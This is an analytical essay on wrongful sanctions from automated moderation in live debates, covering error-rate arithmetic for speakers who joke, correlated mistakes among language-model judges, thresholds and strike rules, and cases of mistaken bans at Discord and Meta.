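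An average error rate can hide how many people are wrongly banned and how many of them are people who joke often. Suppose 5 percent of 3,000 speakers joke often and have an error rate of 15 percent, while everyone else has a rate of 2.37 percent. The average is still 3 percent. If all 3,000 had that average rate, the system would wrongly ban about 63 of them. With the mixed rates, it wrongly bans about 121, including 89 who joke often.

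An error rate of 15 percent seems plausible. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested language models on harmless written statements, including ones that quote hate speech to challenge it. One model, MiniMax, wrongly flagged 27 of 173 of these (15.6 percent), even though its explanations show that it had recognised the quotation. Another, GLM, wrongly flagged 10.4 percent of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6 percent of those about any other group. Much of this gap disappeared in comparisons of sentences that differed only in the group they named, and 8 of GLM's 13 errors on statements about Black people involved reclaimed slurs.

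So what a person usually says can matter more than whom they mention. Neither test included jokes, so the 15 percent figure remains an assumption for them. Dialect has a similar effect. In *How AI Fails* (2025), a toxicity model gave posts in African American English scores that were higher and varied more than those for posts in standard American English, so a single threshold treats the two groups of speakers differently.

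Errors also cluster in time. A running joke can draw three flags in two minutes, and a poor microphone can spoil every transcript of one person's speech. Three such flags may be one mistake repeated. A software fault can affect everyone at once. In late 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives at Meta. If a bug doubled the false positive rate in the example from 3 to 6 percent, an ordinary speaker's chance of a ban would rise from 2.1 to 11.5 percent.

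### Adding a second check

If a second judge reviews every flag and confirms 90 percent of the correct ones and 10 percent of the false ones, 432 correct flags and 178 false ones remain. Precision rises to 71 percent, but 168 of the 600 toxic turns now go without action, up from 120.

The gain is smaller if the second judge tends to make the same mistakes as the first. The last column below shows the results if it confirms half of the false flags instead of a tenth.

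| | Software alone | Second check, 10% of false flags confirmed | Second check, 50% confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 480 | 432 | 432 |
| False flags | 1,782 | 178 | 891 |
| Precision | 21% | 71% | 33% |
| Toxic turns without action | 120 | 168 | 168 |
| Ordinary speaker's chance of a ban | 2.1% | 0.003% | 0.3% |
| Joker's chance of a ban | 60% | 0.3% | 19% |

Even the middle column understates the risk of a ban for people who joke if the second judge is less accurate on jokes than on other remarks. The judge could confirm 10 percent of false flags overall and still confirm half of those on sarcasm.

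Using another language model as the second judge is the cheapest option, and there is good evidence that language models share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94 percent of the time by majority vote. The nine were right 72 percent of the time, hardly better than the best single model, and all nine were wrong on 51 questions. Kohli converts the average correlation between their errors, φ, into a number of independent votes:

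effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

With *k* = 9 judges and φ = 0.39, this comes to about 2.2 votes. The same formula gives about 1.4 votes for two such models.

Better models may not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent for random guessing. More accurate models shared more errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident mistakes of a different kind of automatic judge. The researchers could not rule out that this happened because every judge read the text too literally, which would be a serious weakness in a check on sarcasm.

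None of those three studies dealt with moderation, but Rahman and colleagues tested the idea on toxicity. They ran a second language model on 898 GitHub conversations. It disagreed with the first model on 87, but those included only about 5 percent of the first model's errors. A small statistical program caught 69 percent of the errors by sending 80 conversations to a person. It used the first model's ratings of features such as escalation and subtle criticism to recognise confusing conversations. When the team applied the method to its large collection, the corrections mostly concerned toxicity that the model had missed, so the result is weaker evidence about false flags.

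A more independent check would use evidence that the first judge lacked, such as audio. In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, classifiers that received the audio made no false positives on ambiguous samples. But Chen and colleagues found that audio made one model label more sincere speech as sarcastic. The other participants are probably better second judges, because their mistakes, such as siding with people they agree with, have little to do with wording.

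### Setting the threshold and counting flags

An operator who wants a given precision can work out the highest tolerable false positive rate:

false positive rate = (base rate × recall × (1 − precision)) ÷ ((1 − base rate) × precision)

If 1 percent of turns are toxic and the moderator catches 80 percent of them, about half its flags will be correct at a false positive rate of 0.8 percent. For nine in ten to be correct, the rate must fall to 0.09 percent, about a thirtieth of the rate in the example. Raising the threshold to get there also catches less abuse, so the false positive rate must be even lower. A threshold suitable for sending remarks to a reviewer can therefore be far too low for automatic sanctions.

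Another option is to require more flags before a ban. The table also includes an abusive speaker who makes five toxic turns, each with an 80 percent chance of being flagged. The figures for this speaker include only correct flags.

| Flags needed for a ban | Ordinary speaker | Joker | Abusive speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1% | 60% | 94% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 35% | 74% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 17% | 33% |

The change protects ordinary speakers almost completely. But when a ban takes five flags, the joker still has a 17 percent chance of being banned, while two-thirds of abusive speakers escape a ban. Counting flags cannot separate the joker from abusive speakers because the joker looks like a mild offender to the software.

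How long flags stay on record also matters. According to *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025), YouTube removes a channel after three strikes within 90 days, while Facebook applies restrictions of increasing length. If a deliberation platform never deleted flags, an ordinary speaker who took 20 legitimate turns at each of five events would have a 58 percent chance of reaching three false flags. If the count restarted at every event, the chance of at least one ban across the five would be 10 percent. Under a permanent count, anyone who talks a lot will eventually collect three false flags, so flags need to expire.

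Operators can also count several flags from one exchange as one, and count only flags that a person has confirmed. They could make the sanction temporary. In *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, criticises Meta for having no step between letting strikes accumulate and permanently disabling an account for a severe violation. It suggests that a long but time-limited suspension may be fairer where there are mitigating factors.

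### How many jokes a test needs

All of these calculations need separate false positive rates for jokes and rhetorical questions. Precision is easier to measure, because reviewers only have to read a random sample of flags, as *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) explains. But a sample of flags does not show how many jokes were not flagged, so the test set has to include legitimate jokes whether or not the software flagged them.

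For a true rate of 3 percent and 95 percent confidence, the formula used earlier for recorded debates gives these sample sizes:

| Margin of error | Legitimate jokes needed | Chance of a wrongful ban across that range |
|---|---|---|
| ± 2 points | about 280 | 0.1% to 7.5% |
| ± 1 point | about 1,120 | 0.7% to 4.4% |
| ± 0.5 points | about 4,470 | 1.3% to 3.1% |

An operator who bans people automatically needs to test at least the 1,120 jokes in the middle row. If one turn in twenty contains a legitimate joke, finding that many means searching about 22,000 turns. A test of 100 jokes can still expose a serious problem with humour. If a system flagged 15 of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for its error rate would be roughly 9 to 23 percent, and if it flagged 3, the interval would be 1 to 8 percent. However, a system with a true error rate of 3 percent has about a 5 percent chance of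 flagging none and appearing perfect.

Labelling errors matter when rates are this low. If 2 percent of the "legitimate" jokes were really insults, and the software caught 80 percent of those, an actual false-positive rate of 3 percent would appear to be 4.5 percent. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes company audits in which two people review a sample and a third settles disagreements. Labels for jokes should also take into account the views of the speaker and the listeners.

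The jokes must also come from many people. Kohli's formula for judges also applies to jokes by the same speaker. If 50 debaters supply ten jokes each, and the errors on one person's jokes have a correlation of 0.2, the 500 jokes provide as much information as about 179 independent ones. Matching 1,120 independent jokes would take about 3,100 jokes at ten per speaker, but about 1,340 at two per speaker.

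## Evidence from people who were wrongly sanctioned

People wrongly banned by automated moderators can describe how the ban happened, whether anyone considered their appeal and what they did next, details that a calculation of the expected number of wrongful bans leaves out. In 2026 journalists collected many such accounts from users of Discord, Facebook and Instagram. None of these bans seems to have started with a joke, so the cases show how wrongful sanctions arise in general and how people contest them. Cases where humour was the cause are harder to document.

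### Discord's grid images

Between May and early July 2026, Discord wrongly banned about 8,200 accounts, then about 200 more in a single weekend. The images that triggered the bans were harmless. *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (Dellinger, 2026) mentions chessboards and Minecraft inventories, the grids that show what a player is carrying. One user said a Minecraft screenshot had led to a permanent ban for child sexual abuse material.

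Discord later explained the fault, and 楊 (2026), in *Discord出大包...AI誤判近萬人被封鎖 傳Minecraft截圖也不行*, set out the explanation for the Taiwanese news site ETtoday:

1. Software compares uploaded images with known illegal ones, and some harmless grids looked similar enough to count as a match.
2. A match should only have stopped the user from uploading images until a member of staff had looked at the picture. A bug banned the whole account instead.
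3. When staff found the picture harmless, a second bug kept the ban in place.

Discord expected false matches and had reviewers ready to catch them, but users stayed banned even after the reviewers cleared the pictures. Calculations about a second check assume that a false flag does no harm once someone has cleared it, and an operator has to test that assumption. A debate platform could flag a test account before each event, have a supervisor clear it and check that its microphone works again.

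An error rate can't be calculated from the 8,200 bans, because neither report gives the number of images checked or the number of correct bans. The case does show how long a fault can last, since Discord was wrongly banning more than a hundred people a day on average but, according to Dellinger, only took notice after the weekend with 200 bans. The company has since restored the accounts.

### Appeals at Meta

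Meta announced in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026) that more advanced AI systems would take over much of the enforcement on Facebook and Instagram in the next few years, and that it would rely less on outside contractors. It also launched an AI assistant that can show users why Meta removed a post and how to appeal. People would still make the final decision when users appeal the loss of an account.

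*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises New York Times interviews with people who had lost accounts. Camille Hanson and her husband, who live in Portugal, ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. In March Meta marked their accounts for deletion, citing fraud and deception. A week later it rejected their appeal and added, "You cannot request another review of this decision."

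Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta staff on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until a newspaper intervened. In another case, Meta restored an influencer's account, banned it again days later over copyright and then restored it a second time.

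Reporters tend to choose striking cases, so these cases are weak evidence of how common wrongful bans are. A petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals has more than 60,000 signatures, but that is weak evidence too, since people can sign without having lost an account. The cases do show that a mistaken ban can survive the official appeal and that publicity can then get it reversed. Someone muted in an online deliberation is unlikely to get such publicity.

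Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. If so, the cases are still evidence about appeals, but not evidence against the new systems. Meta also said the new systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10 percent more violations.

Those figures are averages, so the software could make more mistakes about humour while making fewer overall. If human reviewers make 100 mistakes, 5 of them about jokes, a system that makes 87 could make 15 about jokes. Neither of Meta's two announcements gives a separate figure for jokes or satire. The total number of mistakes can also rise when the error rate falls. If the 13 percent reduction applies to each decision and the software makes twice as many decisions as people did, the number of mistakes rises by 74 percent (2 × 0.87 = 1.74).

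#### What employees say

Some Meta employees told the Guardian in November that the change was going badly. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports their complaints that the AI systems miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and remove posts that break no rule. Some teams have only half or two-thirds of their former staff. One employee said that even users who know someone at Meta struggle to reach a person who can help with "a highly nuanced case". A sarcastic post in a language that few reviewers speak would be an example of such a case.

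The employees see how the system works from the inside, but they are anonymous, and some may be defending jobs that the software threatens. Meta told the Guardian that the same rules apply to everyone and that users can appeal.

The campaign group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, a rise from about 18 a month to about 110, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The group can count only the takedowns it learns of, so some of the rise may come from more people reporting them. Some of the takedowns may also have been correct.

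The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the Financial Times, reports that language models had already taken over about half of the requests that human reviewers used to handle, and that Meta planned to raise the share above 90 percent for some kinds of content by the end of the year. Meta expects these models to handle satire better than its older classifiers, which struggled with it. But the company trains them on human reviewers' past decisions, so if reviewers often misjudged satire, the models may have learned the same mistakes.

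One insider said that the models still remove or shadow-ban harmless posts. Shadow-banning, which hides a person's posts from others without telling the person, makes wrongful sanctions harder to count, because people can't appeal against a sanction they don't know about.

### When a joke was the cause

Showing that a misread joke led to a sanction requires the wording, the context, the rule the moderator applied and a later finding that the remark was humorous. The speaker's account isn't enough, since people also say "only joking" to excuse real insults.

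In a case that the Oversight Board decided in 2021, a Facebook user in the United States had posted a comment in December 2020 with a version of the "two buttons" meme, in which a sweating cartoon character can't decide which of two buttons to press. The user had replaced the character's face with a Turkish flag. One button was labelled with a denial of the Armenian genocide, and the other with the claim that the Armenians had deserved it. Facebook removed the comment under its rule on cruel and insensitive content. After the user appealed, Facebook upheld the removal under its rule on hate speech, without telling the user that the reason had changed.

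A majority of the board overturned the removal because they understood the meme as mocking the Turkish government for holding two contradictory positions. A minority found the user's intention too unclear. The board recommended that Facebook let users say in an appeal that their post was satire, and that human reviewers handle such appeals first.

This case shows that human review doesn't guarantee a correct reading of satire. Two moderators thought the meme broke a rule, although they disagreed about which one, and even the board was divided after studying the case at length. A supervisor in a live debate would have to decide in seconds. Because human moderators made the original decisions, the case doesn't show that software misreads satire.

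The closest larger-scale evidence is the Brazilian study of tweets by drag queens and far-right accounts, but it compared toxicity scores, not sanctions.

### How people react to a removal

In *Did You Suspect the Post Would Be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators had removed one of their posts. Of these users, 18 percent agreed that the removal was appropriate, 37 percent did not understand why it had happened, and 29 percent expressed some frustration. Those who had read the community's rules or received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to think about posting again.

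Not all of the 82 percent who did not accept the removal were wrongly sanctioned, because people who break a rule often feel they had good reason to. The survey also measured whether people intended to post again, not whether they did. Its finding about explanations is the most useful for a debate organiser, because explanations help whether or not the removal was right.

Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021) found in *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* that political conservatives, transgender people and Black people reported more post and account removals than others, but for different kinds of content. Conservatives' removed posts included offensive remarks, misinformation and hate speech. Transgender participants often reported the removal of posts that followed the rules or dealt with queer issues, and Black participants often reported the removal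 of posts about racism. These descriptions come from the participants, and the researchers could not check them against the platforms' records.

Both surveys cover written posts and predate current language models, so they are only a rough guide to live speech. Muting someone in a debate may hurt more than removing a post, because the whole group notices, but a mute usually ends within minutes.

Neither survey measured whether people joke less after a sanction. A platform could find out from its own logs. When two legitimate jokes score just above and just below the threshold, it is mostly luck that only one of the speakers gets a flag. The operator could compare the two groups of speakers afterwards:

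effect of a flag = later jokes per turn, speakers just above the threshold − later jokes per turn, speakers just below it

This would take a lot of data. Suppose one turn in 20 normally contains a joke, and a flag cuts that to one in 25. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop, the operator would need this many turns in each group:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 6,700

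That is about 340 speakers in each group, at 20 turns per speaker. Someone would also have to check that the flagged remarks were legitimate jokes.

### Talking to people instead of banning them

*Taming toxic talk* (Foote, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested a gentler response than removal or a ban. The moderators of seven large Reddit communities let the researchers invite people to talk to a chatbot if they had recently posted toxic comments. The researchers invited only people who had had a comment removed that Perspective scored at least 0.7, or at least 0.85 if the removal was automatic. They required both the removal and the score to reduce the risk of approaching people over a false positive.

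The researchers invited 7,393 people between August 2023 and April 2024, and 893 (12 percent) agreed. A randomly chosen control group never heard from a chatbot, and the rest of those who agreed talked to bots running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. In the first wave, the bots asked why the person had written the removed comment, and then explained the problem, told stories or cited the community's rules. In the second wave, the bots opened with a broader question, such as what makes an online conversation productive.

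Many people found the first bots condescending. One asked, "The actual purpose of this bot is to piss me off, right?" Others objected that the bot lacked the context to tell that their comments weren't toxic. Some were surely making excuses, but people whose jokes had been misread would make the same complaint.

The broader opening seemed to work better. Hostility appeared in 29 percent of conversations in the first wave and 11 percent in the second, while the share with some self-reflection rose from 12 to 34 percent. Some of the change may be due to who took part, since 20 percent of people accepted the invitation in the first wave and only 9 percent in the second.

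The conversations with the bot had no measurable effect on behaviour. In the four weeks after the removal, people who had talked to a bot were no less toxic than the control group and no less likely to have another comment removed. They didn't post less either, so the conversations apparently didn't drive them away. Foote and colleagues suggest that the people who had good conversations may already have been posting few toxic comments, which would leave little room for improvement. Their main measure was a Perspective score, which would improve if someone switched from insults to polite sarcasm but not if someone kept swearing among friends.

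Foote and colleagues suggest that users who talk to a bot in good faith might get a ban lifted. That could suit someone who had actually insulted people, but a person banned over a harmless joke would have to show regret for something that wasn't wrong. Any such scheme would need to let users dispute the violation and have a person review it.

#### Replies that keep the discussion going

A moderator can also respond to a sharp remark by asking a question. *It Is Not Only the Negative that Deserves Attention!* (Jundi, Vecchi and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of moderation, which aims to improve a discussion. The comments came from Regulation Room, a website where Americans discussed proposed federal regulations with the help of professional moderators. Meta's language model Llama 3 followed instructions based on the moderators' guidelines to reply to 100 comments that a professional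 had also answered.

On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated the model's replies 0.80 on average and the professional ones 0.63. When other people saw both replies side by side, they preferred the professional one in 43 percent of cases and the model's in 41 percent. Jundi and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, but it amounts to at most about 6 of 300 judgements, so it is safer to call it a tie. They also excluded one person who chose the model's reply 98 times out of 100, and whose votes would have put the model ahead.

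The generated replies were over a third longer, which may have made them look more thorough. Scores for the professional replies depended more on whether they dealt with a real problem in the comment. The raters also agreed very little (0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Jundi and colleagues had left out replies that policed bad behaviour, so the results show that a model can write helpful questions but don't show whether it can tell a joke from an insult.

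In one of their examples, a commenter dismissed most food allergies as "the paranoid imaginings of overly anxious parents" and asked whether anyone had ever died of a food allergy on a plane, the kind of hostile question a toxicity classifier might flag. The professional moderator did not object to the tone and replied that any data on peanut allergies would be useful to the Department of Transportation. Raters gave this reply only 0.2, the lowest score of any professional reply, and found it neither curious nor encouraging. Still, it kept the commenter in the discussion and treated a probably rhetorical question as one that evidence could answer.

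A moderator could respond to the hospital question in the same spirit, by asking the opponent how hospitals would cover their costs after the tax cut. This works whether or not the question was meant kindly, and a mistake costs only a few seconds. Acting on a flag is worthwhile when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm:

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, or *p* > *H* ÷ (*H* + *B*)

Here *p* is the chance that the remark breaks the rule, *B* is the benefit of acting if it does, and *H* is the harm of acting if it does not. Suppose a mute has a benefit of 4 and a harm of 6, while a question from the moderator has a benefit of 2 and a harm of 0.2. Muting is worthwhile only if *p* is above 60 percent, but asking a question is worthwhile if *p* is above about 9 percent. In the earlier example, 21 percent of the moderator's flags were right, so the organiser should have it ask questions and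 not mute anyone. The benefit and harm values are invented, but milder responses will generally be worthwhile at lower levels of certainty.

### What a discussion loses

A wrongful mute also deprives the other participants of whatever the speaker would have contributed, and sarcasm may be a useful part of that. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* analysed 1.15 million German tweets from 2015 to 2018, when an organised far-right group was active on Twitter. The study used classifiers to estimate how likely each tweet was to contain hate speech, and whether it offered a plain opinion, a constructive comment, an insult or sarcasm (including irony and cynicism). It then examined what followed.

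In 3,569 long discussions, more sarcasm was linked to less hate speech in the long run, especially when the far-right group was present, though in some discussions hate rose briefly first. Sarcasm was also linked to less hate on average from one tweet to the next and from one day to the next, but these results could have been due to chance. Plain opinions without insults were most consistently linked to less hate. Constructive comments, such as facts and honest questions, had mixed results and were sometimes followed by more extreme speech.

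The study is observational, so it can't rule out that people are more sarcastic in discussions that would have calmed down anyway. It also depends on a classifier's ability to spot sarcasm. The finding may not apply to a moderated debate about a tax, which is very different from a Twitter thread under attack by an organised group. Sarcasm among a dozen strangers may simply hurt someone's feelings. The evidence is still a reason not to treat sarcasm as a lesser form of abuse.

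Removing toxic remarks can also change which subjects people discuss. Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024), in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, measured this on 5 million political tweets from the United States. They turned each tweet into a vector, as some relevance programs do, and compared the whole collection before and after removing the toxic ones. Their measure is the Bhattacharyya distance, which shows how little two distributions overlap. If each tweet were a single number instead of a vector, it would be:

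distance = ¼ × (*m*₁ − *m*₂)² ÷ (*s*₁² + *s*₂²) + ½ × ln[(*s*₁² + *s*₂²) ÷ (2 × *s*₁ × *s*₂)]

*m*₁ and *s*₁ are the average and the standard deviation (a measure of spread) before removal, and *m*₂ and *s*₂ are the same quantities afterwards. The first part of the distance grows when the average meaning shifts, and the second grows when the range of meanings narrows or widens. Removing tweets at random left the distance almost unchanged. Removing tweets with a Perspective score above 0.8 changed the collection about as much as deleting 4 of its 67 topics.

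Some of that change is intended, since moderation should leave less abuse in the collection. Habibi and colleagues therefore removed the part of the vectors that reflected toxicity, repeated the test, and still found a shift. Some topics evidently attract more heated language, so a toxicity filter removes more of what people say about them. The study doesn't show how many of the removed tweets were jokes or sarcasm.

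Using a language model to rewrite the toxic tweets in milder words changed the collection less than removing them did. Rewriting is less suitable for spoken jokes. "Hospitals need the money that this tax raises" keeps the argument of the hospital question, but the listeners have already heard the original, and the opponent no longer has to face its challenge.

#### The cost of leaving abuse up

Conversations also lose participants when a moderator never sanctions anyone. Habibi and colleagues cite research showing that toxic language discourages people from taking part and disproportionately silences minority groups. Because these people have no record of a sanction, they don't appear in counts of wrongful bans or surveys of people who lost posts.

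According to the OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation Rollback Leads to Surge in Online Abuse* (2026), abusive Facebook comments aimed at US lawmakers tripled after Meta cut back its moderation in early 2025. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, linked the rise to Meta's decision. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of that decision from other changes in American politics at the time, but a tripling would be hard to dismiss.

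An organiser therefore has to count both the people who are wrongly muted and the people who leave because of someone's joke. If a joke about one participant's accent makes that person leave, the debate loses as much as it would from a wrongful mute. The organiser can find out which problem is larger by privately asking all participants after each event, including those who left early, whether they held back and why.

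### Notice, reasons and human review

People can contest a sanction only if they know about it, know the reason for it and can reach someone who is able to reverse it. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act gives users of many online services these rights:

| | Article 17 | Article 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Hosting services of any size | Online platforms, generally excluding firms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or total assets |
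| What the user receives | A statement of reasons, at the latest when the restriction starts | A free way to complain for at least six months after the decision |
| Rules on automation | The statement must mention any use of automated means in reaching the decision | Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, which can't rest on automated means alone |

Article 17 covers removals, account suspensions and limits on a post's visibility, so it applies to shadow-bans. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, name the law or rule applied and explain how to challenge that decision. Under Article 21, users can take a dispute with an online platform to a certified body outside the company, and they can always go to court. Meta's message telling the Hansons they could not request another review therefore didn't rule out every kind of challenge available to users in Portugal.

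The law fits live debates less well. A hosting service stores information for its users, and an online platform also spreads that information to the public. A video call that only carries speech between participants may not count as hosting. A service that stores recordings is more likely to count, but a closed room with a dozen invited people is not public, so Article 20 would probably not apply. Many organisers of deliberations are also small enough to be exempt.

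They could still adopt the same standards voluntarily. A notice to the debater might read: "Your microphone is off for two minutes. Software flagged your question about hospitals and good wishes as a possible insult. No person has reviewed this yet. Press here to ask a supervisor to listen." It states the sanction and its length, the remark, the rule, the software's role and how to appeal.

Appeals would also help the organiser find mistakes, but they don't accurately show how common mistakes are. Suppose 300 of 1,000 sanctions are wrong, and 60 percent of the wrongly sanctioned people appeal, but only 30 percent of the others do. Then 180 appeals are justified and 210 are not, so 46 percent of appeals are justified, compared with 30 percent of sanctions that were wrong. If wrongly sanctioned people are less likely to appeal than the others, perhaps because they have already left, the percentage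 of justified appeals will be too low instead.

Six months is ample time for someone who has lost an account to complain, but a debater needs an answer before the agenda item ends. A supervisor who finds the hospital question fair can give the debater the floor again and tell the group that the software made a mistake.
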